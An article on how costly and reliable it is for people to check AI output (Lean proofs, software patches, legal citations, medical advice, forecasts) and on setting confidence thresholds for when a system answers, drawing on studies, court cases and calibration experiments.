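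Sometimes a problem's intended meaning is unclear from the start. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an early AI proof that resolved one version of the problem, but mathematicians weren't sure it was the intended one. A later run produced the proof they accepted as a full resolution.

AI reviewers catch many faulty statements, but not reliably enough to replace a person. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 197 formal statements from real Lean projects, along with the definitions needed to read them. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% correctly, while calling every statement faulty would have scored 56%. GPT-6 Astra supplied most of the reference judgments, and a person decided only the cases it was unsure of, so the score partly measures agreement between two OpenAI models.

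A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a polynomial with a proof that factored the polynomial wrongly, and asked for the proof in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right factors, so its compiling was no evidence for the original argument. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. One written lemma bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They conclude that the Lean code doesn't establish the written lemma, but they don't claim the lemma is false. A user can rely on Lean when building on the theorem, but has to check the written lemma before reusing it.

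Getting an answer into Lean may also be the expensive part. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports spending about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and servers to formalize a theorem that mathematicians already accepted. Proofs can be quick and cheap when someone has already written the formal statement. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a benchmark about Rust programs, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. The paper does not establish how well this would work for customers' software, where somebody must write the specifications from scratch.

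### Code with tests

A test suite is as easy to run as a proof checker, but it covers only the inputs its writers thought of. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch for Django, a toolkit for building websites, that was meant to change how the function escape() rewrites special characters. The patch passed every test because the tests checked only that function's output. None of them ran the code that later processes web addresses, where the patch was wrong.

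Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how common such errors are. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches for 500 real software issues, and 85.0% of the patches passed the hidden tests. An AI auditor then wrote new tests for each passing patch, looking for an input on which the patch failed but the developers' own fix worked. Only 58.2% of the 500 survived, so about 32% of the passing patches were wrong by this standard. (The paper gives 26.8%, which is the share of all 500 tasks.)

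These figures also give a rough estimate of how many errors the tests missed. If every patch that failed was wrong, then 41.8% of all patches were wrong and the tests rejected only 15% of all patches, so they missed 64% of the wrong ones. Passing the tests raised the chance that a patch was right from 58% to only 68%. A user who relies on the tests alone benefits on average only if a hidden bug does less than about 2.2 times as much harm as a good fix does good.

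The 64% may be too high, because some of the differences from the developers' fix may involve behavior not specified in the issue. Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. Even at that rate, if 85% of patches passed, the tests would have missed about 31% of the wrong ones.

Better tests can close some of the gap. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways to strengthen them. The first is to trace which parts of the program a patch affects and write tests for any part that the existing tests never run. The second is to create plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then write new tests that reject them.

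A formal proof would cover all inputs, but as in mathematics, it depends on someone stating correctly what the code should do. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, the share of patches that passed the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. When the model wrote its own specification, the share barely changed from 85.0%. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other AI models. The most common fault was leaving out some of the required behavior.

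### Facts and citations

A user can often check a fact faster than a proof or a patch, but the speed depends on what the answer claims. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) notes that a user can find out whether a link is real by clicking it. Checking whether the page supports the claim takes longer, as it did for the lawyer. A broken link is weaker evidence than a working one, since the page may have moved.

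Checking answers against a list has the same weakness. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players would settle some answers at once, but a name that isn't on it would still take work to check. A system should therefore give users details they can confirm directly, such as the player's club and years of play.

Other factual claims look simple but require judgment. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the example of a politician's claim that he cut the size of a state government. Anyone can quickly guess whether it is true, but being confident requires finding the budgets and deciding whether "size" means spending or staff and whether to adjust for inflation. Two careful people could reach different verdicts, partly because there is no agreed standard for a correct answer.

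### Medical advice

Medical answers range from facts that anyone can look up to judgments that nobody can confirm in time. Suppose a patient develops a rash after starting a new drug and asks a model about it. The model could make four claims:

- Rashes are a known side effect of this drug.
- This rash comes from the drug.
- It will clear up within a week.
- It is safe to keep taking the drug in the meantime.

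The patient can check the claim about side effects against the leaflet in a minute. Only a clinician can judge the cause of the rash, and even they may be unsure. The patient can check the prediction that the rash will clear up by waiting. But if the advice to keep taking the drug is wrong, the patient may learn this only by having a serious reaction, when it is too late to avoid it.

A patient's recovery isn't strong evidence that medical advice was good. Many illnesses clear up without treatment, so a patient who follows bad advice may recover and credit the advice. A researcher can check whether a treatment works by comparing many patients who did and didn't get it, but a single patient can't make that comparison.

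Missed errors matter even more when the stakes are high. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, as illustrations rather than measurements. If nobody checks, the confidence thresholds for answering are 99% and 50%. Suppose a nurse looks up a suggested dose before giving it, the lookup misses 1% of errors, and we subtract 0.05 for the effort of looking it up. With a penalty of 100, the threshold falls from 99% to about 53%. If the lookup missed only 0.1% of errors, the threshold would fall to 14%.

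If a model applies one threshold to the whole reply about the rash, it has to either withhold the side effect, which the patient can check, or release the advice to keep taking the drug, which they can't check safely. It is better to split a reply into claims and apply a threshold to each. The model could then list the known side effects and tell the patient to ask a clinician or pharmacist whether to keep taking the drug.

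### Forecasts

A forecast is easy to check once the event has happened, but most users have to act before then. A shop owner who uses a sales forecast to order a week's stock can correct the order the following week. But if the owner signs a ten-year lease because of a forecast, a year of actual sales figures will come too late to change that decision.

Even then, one result isn't enough to judge the system's calibration. Someone would need roughly 84 independent forecasts to distinguish a system whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time. With that many forecasts, the 10-point gap is twice the expected sampling error.

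Results that come too late to help the shop owner who has signed the lease can still help the developer improve the confidence figures that later users see. The same applies to many answers that aren't presented as forecasts. Business strategy advice, for example, usually rests on predictions about customers or competitors, which a developer can score after six months if the system recorded them at the time.

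### The same answer with different checkers

The answers to the five questions can differ between users, even for the same output. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of having fixed a bug, and λ is 2. An engineer reads the change, runs it and catches 90% of errors, and the effort counts as 0.02. A novice runs the program once, sees no error message and assumes it works. This catches only 20% of errors, and the effort counts as 0.05. The threshold is about 18% for the engineer and 63% for the novice, so the model should give the fix to the engineer but not to the novice.

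The model could make the same fix easier for the novice to check. If the code works out the day of the week for any date, the model could suggest trying ten dates whose weekdays the novice already knows. This test requires no programming knowledge, but it will miss an error that affects only leap years unless one of the dates exposes it.

The table below gives rough thresholds for the five domains, assuming the user does the check described. Only the 64% for code comes from a measurement. The other figures are assumptions, which a developer should replace with estimates for their own users. Errors found too late to undo count as missed.

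| Answer and checker | Checking cost (c) | Delay | Errors missed | Assumed λ | Rough threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof of a statement that experts have vetted | 0.001 | Minutes to a day | 0.1% | 9 | 1% |
| Lean proof of an AI-written statement that nobody reads | 0.001 | No check of the statement | 100% of wrong statements | 9 | 90%, for the statement |
| Software patch, run against the project's tests | 0.001 | Seconds to minutes | 64% | 2 | 56% |
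| Citation, looked up to see whether it exists | 0.05 | Minutes | 1% | 9 | 13% |
| Citation, read to see whether it supports the claim | 0.2 | Minutes to an hour | 10% | 9 | 58% |
| Drug dose, looked up by a nurse before use | 0.05 | Minutes | 1% | 100 | 53% |
| Diagnosis, acted on by a patient without seeing a clinician | No check in time | Weeks, or never | 100% | 100 | 99% |
| Yes-or-no forecast behind an irreversible decision | 0 | Months to years | 100% | 2 | 67% |
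| Yes-or-no forecast, with half the damage reversible | 0 | Months to years | 50% | 2 | 50% |

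## Finding out whether users will check, and making it easier

Many lawyers don't check AI output, even though they should be among the most reliable checkers. Looking up a legal citation takes a few minutes, and a lawyer who files an invented one risks a fine. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, most of it citations of cases that don't exist. The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

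The database listed 2,184 cases on October 12. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded it that day and counted 1,492 cases from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. US cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. A model that invents fewer citations would lower the count even if lawyers' habits stayed the same, so the fall is not evidence that they have started checking.

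The Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* shows how a check can fail even after someone has pointed out the errors. In January 2026 a lawyer filed a brief that an AI tool had helped revise. Five days later the opposing side reported that it contained invented citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. According to the judge, Vice Chancellor Will (2026), the lawyer admitted filing the brief without verifying the citations and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. He filed a corrected brief the next day, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. One of them cited a real decision for a principle about the financial interests of people who run companies. Anyone who read the decision would have found that it is about spending company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle.

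Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalize the firm.

In a contract dispute in Mississippi, both sides filed invented citations. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) describes how one lawyer on each side used AI to prepare a filing, and the local lawyer working with them did not check it. One firm required its lawyers to verify AI output, but a partner there ignored the rule. A lawyer from the other side apologized to the judge in January and then submitted more invented material to a different court. A developer who wants to know whether users check answers should therefore look at what those users do and give little weight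 to their employers' rules.

### Measuring how often people check

Charlotin's database can't show what share of lawyers check AI output, because it covers only errors that a court noticed and discussed. As Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

To set a threshold for users who check only some of the time, a developer needs to know how many check, how much time and effort each check takes, and what share of errors they catch. The developer can roughly estimate the first two from usage logs, which can record whether a user opened a cited source, ran a test before accepting some code, or accepted a long answer two seconds after it appeared. But a user may open a source without reading it, or check an answer in another program that the logs don't cover.

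Planting known errors can test users as well as checks, and it is a better measure than logs. The share of planted errors that users correct or report falls both when users skip checks and when their checks fail. Someone must be able to stop the planted errors before they do harm, so the method suits internal trials and drafts that will get a second review. Users who know about the test may check more carefully than usual, making the result too favorable.

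The sample of planted errors has to be fairly large. In the earlier example of the lawyer, where the guess had a 40% chance of being right and the error penalty was 9, the guess was worth giving only if users caught more than about 93% of errors. If users catch 95 out of 100 planted errors, their true rate could easily be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The developer would need to plant several hundred errors to know whether the rate is above 93%.

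### Deciding when to show a code suggestion

GitHub Copilot, an AI programming tool, suggests code in gray text when a programmer pauses. The programmer can accept the suggestion with a keystroke or reject it by continuing to type, and Copilot logs the choice. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues used these logs to work out which suggestions were worth a programmer's attention. They studied the August 2022 version of Copilot, which was far less capable than current tools, but their method doesn't depend on how good the suggestions are.

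They count everything in time. Let W be the time the programmer would need to write the code unaided, V the time to check a suggestion, L the time spent waiting for it, and E the time to edit it after accepting it. If the programmer accepts with probability a, and a rejected suggestion leaves all the writing still to do, then showing the suggestion takes an average of

V + L + aE + (1 − a)W.

Hiding it takes W. Showing it therefore saves time when

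a > (V + L)/(W − E).

Suppose a programmer would take 60 seconds to write a piece of code. A suggestion takes 1 second to arrive and 9 seconds to check, and it needs 10 seconds of editing if accepted. The system should then show the suggestion if the programmer has more than a 20% chance of accepting it. This is the same rule as p > c for answers that users always check, except that p is the chance of acceptance instead of correctness, and the value of a good answer is W − E, the writing time minus the editing time.

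Mozannar and colleagues had two weeks of logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who accepted about one in five of the 168,807 suggestions they were shown. They first tried to predict how long a programmer would take to check a suggestion, but their best model explained only 13% of the variation, little better than guessing the median every time. So they predicted only whether the programmer would accept the suggestion, and were right 81% of the time.

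The delay between a suggestion and the programmer's response is hard to interpret because the programmer may be reading the suggestion, thinking about something else or looking at documentation. In a separate study, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each point. A model predicted acceptance with 84% accuracy using those labels and 62% without them, so whether people accept an answer depends partly on what they are doing when it arrives.

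The finished filter works in two steps. It first looks only at the code written so far, and if a rejection already seems almost certain, it doesn't generate a suggestion. Otherwise it generates one and then decides whether to show it. In a test on past sessions, it could hide 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9%, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

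The filter is less harmless than those rejection rates suggest. The programmers had accepted only 22.5% of suggestions in the test, so the aggressive setting would have hidden about a fifth of the ones they accepted, and the milder setting about 6%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that the aggressive setting would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. The rate works out to 38% from the paper's other figures. GitHub later put a minimal version of the filter into Copilot. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that the test on past sessions can't establish whether programmers finish their work sooner with the filter.

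They also found that treating acceptance as the goal can favor very short suggestions, which people readily accept but which save them almost no work. They took correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and scored the fragments with a model of acceptance. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the top-scoring fragment was in the shortest fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40, it was just the first word or symbol.

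Acceptance rates alone are also a poor guide for setting an answering threshold, because a programmer who accepts every suggestion unread has the same perfect rate as one who carefully checks a series of correct suggestions. Whoever sets the threshold needs to combine acceptance logs with planted errors, or with a record of which accepted suggestions later had to be fixed.

### How a policy changes its users

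The Copilot filter treats users' habits as fixed, but people may check more or less depending on what the system gives them. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) analyzes a mathematical model of someone who receives AI advice, decides how much further to investigate, and then acts. In the model, accurate advice can make the final decision worse because the person investigates less.

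In the main example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the patient is severely ill and treatment is worth +3, a 30% chance that the patient is at low risk and would benefit slightly (+1), and a 60% chance that treatment would do harm (−3). Not treating is worth 0. The doctor can order tests, but more informative tests take more effort.

Now an AI system always correctly tells the doctor whether the patient is severely ill. If so, the doctor treats the patient. If not, treatment has a one in three chance of helping slightly and a two in three chance of causing harm, so the doctor does nothing.

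| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the decision for the patient | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Effort spent on tests | 0.244 | 0 |
| Value after subtracting effort | 0.120 | 0.300 |

Without the advice, testing was worth the effort because it could find both the severely ill patients and the low-risk ones who would benefit from treatment. Once the AI system has identified the severely ill, the small benefit to low-risk patients no longer justifies the effort, so the doctor stops testing and the low-risk patients who would benefit go untreated. The average decision is 17.6% worse for patients, even though the doctor has acted sensibly given the effort testing takes.

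Chen and colleagues also prove that when there are only two possibilities, such as a citation that either supports an argument or doesn't, advice never lowers the average quality of the decision, whatever the stakes. But the proof assumes that people interpret the advice perfectly, so it doesn't rule out harm when they trust an answer more than they should, as the clinicians and wildlife spotters sometimes did in the experiments described earlier.

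A system that answers more selectively may also lead its users to check less. Suppose a model answers 100 legal questions and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. Lawyers check a random 95% of the answers and always catch an error when they check, so on average one error gets through. If each correct answer earns 1 point, each uncaught error loses 9 and each check loses 0.05, the total is about 66 points. The developer then raises the threshold, and the model gives only 60 answers, of which 57 are right and 3 wrong. If the lawyers notice the improvement and check only 60% of answers, an average of 1.2 errors get through and the total falls to about 44. Even if they had kept checking 95%, the total would have been only about 53, because when users check nearly every answer, withholding 23 correct answers loses more than withholding 17 wrong ones gains.

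With a 5% chance of error and a penalty of 9, an unchecked answer does an expected 0.45 points of harm, nine times the value of the time a check takes, so the lawyers should have gone on checking. But a lawyer may bear only a small part of that harm. If 0.5 points of the penalty fall on the lawyer and 8.5 on the client, a check is worth the lawyer's own time only when more than one answer in ten is wrong. Such a lawyer would check the first system's answers and trust the second's. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a case in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony. The lawyer paid a fine, while the client had a murder conviction at stake.

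A developer who changes the threshold should therefore try the new one on a random group of users and measure again how much they check. Chen and colleagues recommend recording follow-up tests, searches and reviews along with final decisions. If users may stop checking without warning, the safest threshold is the one for unchecked answers, λ/(1 + λ).

### When somebody else has to check

In the Delaware case, the opposing lawyers were the first to check the citations, and their client presumably paid for their time. The judge then had to deal with the errors too. Someone who sends an AI-written answer to another person can overlook most of the work of checking it, because other people do it.

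The same thing can happen to software maintainers, who look after a program and investigate bug reports. Suppose a genuine report saves a project 20 hours of work, and a maintainer needs 2 hours to check each report. Someone using an AI system can produce and send one in a minute. Counting only the sender's time, c is less than 0.001, so a report with a 1% chance of being right seems worth sending. But 100 such reports take the maintainer 200 hours to check and turn up one genuine bug, which saves 20 hours. Including the maintainer's time raises c to about 0.1, so the sender should hold back any report with less than a 10% chance of being right.

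Even a 10% threshold is too low if the maintainer has no time to spare. With 10 hours a week, they can investigate five reports, and a sixth with a 15% chance of being right may delay one with a 60% chance. The threshold then has to rise until the maintainer can investigate every report that meets it.

The sender can also do some of the checking. If the AI system writes a short program meant to trigger the bug, it can run the program and discard the report if the bug doesn't appear. A maintainer can then repeat the test in a few minutes, though they may still have to judge whether the behavior is really a fault. Some courts are similarly moving the work of checking back to the sender. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited.

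Adding another checker doesn't help much if each person relies on the other. 404 Media's *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI, Cancels Trial* reports that the Mississippi judge called the case an example of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp". If two people must approve an answer, a developer should measure how many errors get past both. Multiplying their separate error rates gives too low a figure when the second person checks less because the first has already signed.

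### Answers that reach readers who can't check

An answer may also spread well beyond the person who asked for it. Cole's *Why Do AI Models Hallucinate?* lists three reports from large consulting firms. In 2025 Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$439,000 report that contained invented quotations from a judge. In May 2026 EY withdrew a report in which 16 of 27 citations were fabricated, misattributed or broken. A month later KPMG withdrew a report about AI (see Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*) after an outside analysis found that only 5 of its 45 citations checked out.

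Very little checking would have exposed these problems before publication. Checking three of EY's 27 citations at random would have given a 94% chance of finding at least one bad one, and checking two of KPMG's would have given a 99% chance. Readers could have done the same, but they usually assume that a well-known firm has checked its sources. Many also see a report's claims secondhand, in a summary or news story without the citations.

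The system's threshold for answering should therefore depend on the last person who will rely on the answer. A consultant who asks for a statistic may see that the model is only 60% confident in it, but the report's readers won't see that if the consultant pastes in only the statistic. Unless the consultant checks the statistic first, the model should apply the threshold for unchecked answers.

A system often can't tell where its answer will end up, but it may be able to infer this from the request. Someone who asks for "a paragraph for our annual report" will probably publish it. The system could leave any claims below the unchecked threshold out of the paragraph and list them separately for the user to confirm. The user can still use these weak guesses, but has to add them deliberately.

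### When explanations help people catch errors

A system can make an uncertain answer easier to check instead of withholding it. One way is to explain the answer, though explanations often fail to reduce overreliance, the tendency to accept an AI system's wrong answers.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suggested that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They ran five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. Paying participants more for correct answers also made them rely less on wrong advice.

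Explanations work unusually well for mazes, because anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it works. In a review of earlier experiments, *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argued that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Most explanations in the studies they reviewed didn't do this. For example, an explanation of a medical diagnosis might list the symptoms that influenced the system without giving the doctor any way to tell whether the diagnosis is right.

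In the model by Chen and colleagues, making advice easier to interpret sometimes leads people to worse decisions, because they rely on the advice and skip an investigation that would have told them more. A developer should test an explanation by planting errors and counting how many more of them users catch with the explanation than without it. Users' ratings of how clear or helpful an explanation is don't measure whether it helps them catch errors.

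### Making an answer cheaper to check

A link to a source helps users check an answer against something the model didn't write, but only if the source contains the claim. Perplexity is a search tool that attaches citations to its answers. *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that the firm Haus Research checked 1,826 citations Perplexity gave for factual claims about technology companies, and found that 34.7% led to pages that wouldn't open or contained none of the cited figures.

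Bad links remove much of the benefit of good ones. Suppose a user spends 0.20 units of effort finding a source from scratch and 0.05 confirming a claim on a page that contains it. If every link were good, links would save 75% of the effort. If 34.7% are bad, and the user has to search from scratch after checking a bad page, the average effort is about 0.12, a saving of 40%. The developer should have a program open each page and look for the cited figure before showing the link.

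Retrieving real documents before answering doesn't solve the problem either. A 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library found that legal research tools that work this way still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

Some checks need no help from the user. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a service from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. A developer can run it on every answer, whether or not lawyers look up the case themselves. But the service doesn't test whether the case supports the argument. If a citation has a 40% chance of being right, and half of the wrong ones are nonexistent, removing those raises the chance for the rest to only 57%. An unchecked answer needs a 90% chance when λ is 9, so somebody still has to read the case.

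The system can make checking easier by showing the exact paragraph of the cited case. Suppose that half of lawyers read the case, that the effort of reading it is scored at 0.20, and that those who read it catch 90% of errors. The threshold is then 85%. If showing the paragraph cuts the effort to 0.05 but no more lawyers read it, the threshold falls by only about a point, to 84%. If the share who read it also rises to 95%, the threshold falls to 59%. Nearly all the benefit of an easier check comes from more people doing it, so a developer has to measure again how many users check after adding a link or a quotation.

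A program should copy the paragraph directly from the court's records. If the model writes the quotation itself, the user has to check that as well. The Delaware brief contained invented quotations too.

When there is no source to cite, a system can tell the user what to look for if the answer is wrong. A model that blames a slow website on a particular database query can explain how to time that query. If the query takes only five milliseconds, the user can discard the diagnosis without understanding how the model reached it. Tests let the user check code in the same way, but if the same model writes both, a misunderstanding of the task may affect both the code and the tests. It is safer to ask the user for one or two examples of what the code should do and build the tests from those.

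None of these methods shows users what an answer leaves out. Hicks describes a test of AI-written legal briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. Every citation in such a brief may be real and accurate, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice a missing argument. A system that offers to list all the arguments on one side should therefore treat "this list is complete" as a separate claim, and make it only when it is as confident as it would need to be for an answer that nobody checks.

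## Choosing a confidence signal and setting the cutoff

A system needs a confidence score before it can apply a cutoff. Many developers who build on a language model can't retrain it, but they can add selective prediction around it in three steps. They give every answer a score, use held-out questions with known answers to measure how often answers with that score are right, and choose a cutoff for each setting based on how well people there check answers. The score can be anything that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It doesn't have to be a probability, because the second step converts it into one.

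### A worked example

Suppose a developer runs a legal research model on 1,000 questions that experts have already answered, and gives each of the model's answers a raw score between 0 and 1. The developer then sorts the answers by score and divides them into five bands of 200.

| Raw score | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 200 | 160 | 80% |
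| 0.80 to 0.90 | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| Below 0.60 | 200 | 10 | 5% |

A new answer's calibrated confidence is the share of earlier answers in the same score band that were right. Here the raw scores are far too high in the middle of the range, where answers scoring 0.80 to 0.90 are right only 55% of the time.

With fewer held-out questions the bands get noisy, and a smooth curve works better. Terven and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its answers was true and took the difference z between its internal scores for the words "True" and "False". They then calculated confidence as

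1/(1 + e^−(az + b)),

with a and b fitted to 500 graded answers. Before this correction, a filter on the model's judgment answered 71.0% of the test questions and got 35.7% of those wrong, which was worse than never answering under their scoring. Afterwards it answered 20.2%, got 23.0% wrong and came out slightly ahead. The order of the answers had not changed.

The *risk–coverage curve* shows how selective risk changes with coverage as the cutoff moves. The next table gives the curve for the legal model, along with total scores if nobody checks the answers and if everyone does but the check misses 1 error in 100. Both sets of scores use the lawyer's numbers from earlier, a penalty of 9 for each error and 0.05 for each check.

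| Lowest raw score answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Total if nobody checks | Total if everyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 5.0% | +100 | +179 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 12.5% | −100 | +326 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 23.3% | −800 | +417 |
| 0.60 | 80% | 36.3% | −2,100 | +444 |
| 0 (answer everything) | 100% | 48.0% | −3,800 | +427 |

If nobody checks the answers, the threshold is 90% confidence, and only the top band meets it. If everyone checks, the threshold is 13%, so the cutoff drops to a raw score of 0.60. The system then answers four times as many questions, and more than a third of its answers are wrong.

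A developer who used the raw scores without calibrating them would set the cutoff for unchecked answers at 0.90 and lose 100 points instead of gaining 100.

### Token probabilities

The score that takes the least computation comes from the model's own output. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each one a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Averaging their logarithms instead avoids penalizing an answer just for being long.

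An answer's probability reflects its wording as well as its content. If a true statement could be phrased in fifty ways, each phrasing gets a low probability. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that an answer's probability becomes a weaker indicator of its correctness as the answer gets longer.

Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off. In a formula fitted to predict correctness from six signals, the answer's token probability had a positive weight (+0.129) with reasoning off and a negative one (−0.176) with it on. So with reasoning on and the other signals held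 fixed, a higher probability went with a wrong answer. The signal might behave differently on its own, and in the larger Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes. A developer should check whether a higher probability goes with right or wrong answers for the exact model and mode in use.

### The model's judgment of its own answer

Asking a model whether its answer is true takes one more run. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether that run is worth it, using five small open-weight models and two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge has science questions from school exams, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

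The table gives each signal's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal with no information gets 0.5.

| Model | ARC: average token probability | ARC: total probability | ARC: own judgment | TruthfulQA: average token probability | TruthfulQA: total probability | TruthfulQA: own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
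| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

Self-judgment was the best confidence signal for Qwen-7B. If at most 10% of its answers may be wrong, the model can answer 46% of the science questions using self-judgment, 33% using total probability, and less than 1% using average token probability.

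On TruthfulQA, self-judgment did worse than average token probability for three models. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so it tended to be surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B fell from 0.614 to about chance. Qwen-1.5B fell to 0.548 with one wording of the question but rose slightly to 0.620 with another. Phalod tentatively suggests that a model may notice shaky reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. A model that has learned a misconception will presumably endorse it when asked again.

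DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B also did slightly worse on the science questions, but there it and TinyLlama had little knowledge to judge. Both got about 28% right, when guessing among four options gives 25%. As Althoubi explains, no signal drawn from a model's output can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If a model has accuracy A and a guess is right with probability g, the model really knows a share K = (A − g)/(1 − g) of the answers, and the highest AUROC it can reach is

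K/A + (1 − K)g/(2A).

For 28% accuracy on four-option questions, that ceiling is about 0.57.

Total probability needs no extra run, and on TruthfulQA it beat self-judgment for all five models. Using it sometimes changes which answer is chosen, though, so the two signals were not always compared on the same answers. Phalod also found cases where self-judgment ranked answers better but gave less accurate probabilities, so self-judgment still needs calibrating. All five models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are best treated as a reason to test self-judgment on the model at hand against both total probability and the average.

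### Agreement between samples

A developer can also ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Because the wording of the answers varies, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had the model decide which answers meant the same thing. Althoubi compared twelve signals and found that agreement was the strongest. A combination of six signals did no better than agreement alone on tests it had not been fitted to.

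Agreement between samples fails as a confidence signal when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeat it. Althoubi cites a result from that work in which a disagreement measure had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 for self-consistent ones.

Reasoning makes a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. Turning reasoning on raised it in all ten of his comparisons, including from 30% to 49% for Qwen3-32B on a set of math problems. But reasoning also made mistakes rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement remained a strong signal in both modes, though Qwen3-8B's AUROC on those math problems was a little lower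 with reasoning on (0.918 against 0.952).

### Debate between a prover and a verifier

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) made a model defend its answer to try to catch errors that it repeats. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into three to five claims. Another, the verifier, challenges the weakest claim, reads the reply, and eventually accepts or rejects the argument. An answer passes if the verifier accepts the argument and the prover never changed the answer during the exchange.

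The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. The verifier passed 77% of answers, and 84.2% of those were right. A stricter verifier, which had to make at least one challenge, passed 65%, of which 89.9% were right. Selecting answers by agreement across repeated samples was more accurate than using either verifier. Sonnet gave the same answer in all eight samples on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right, though this took eight model runs per question instead of three to six.

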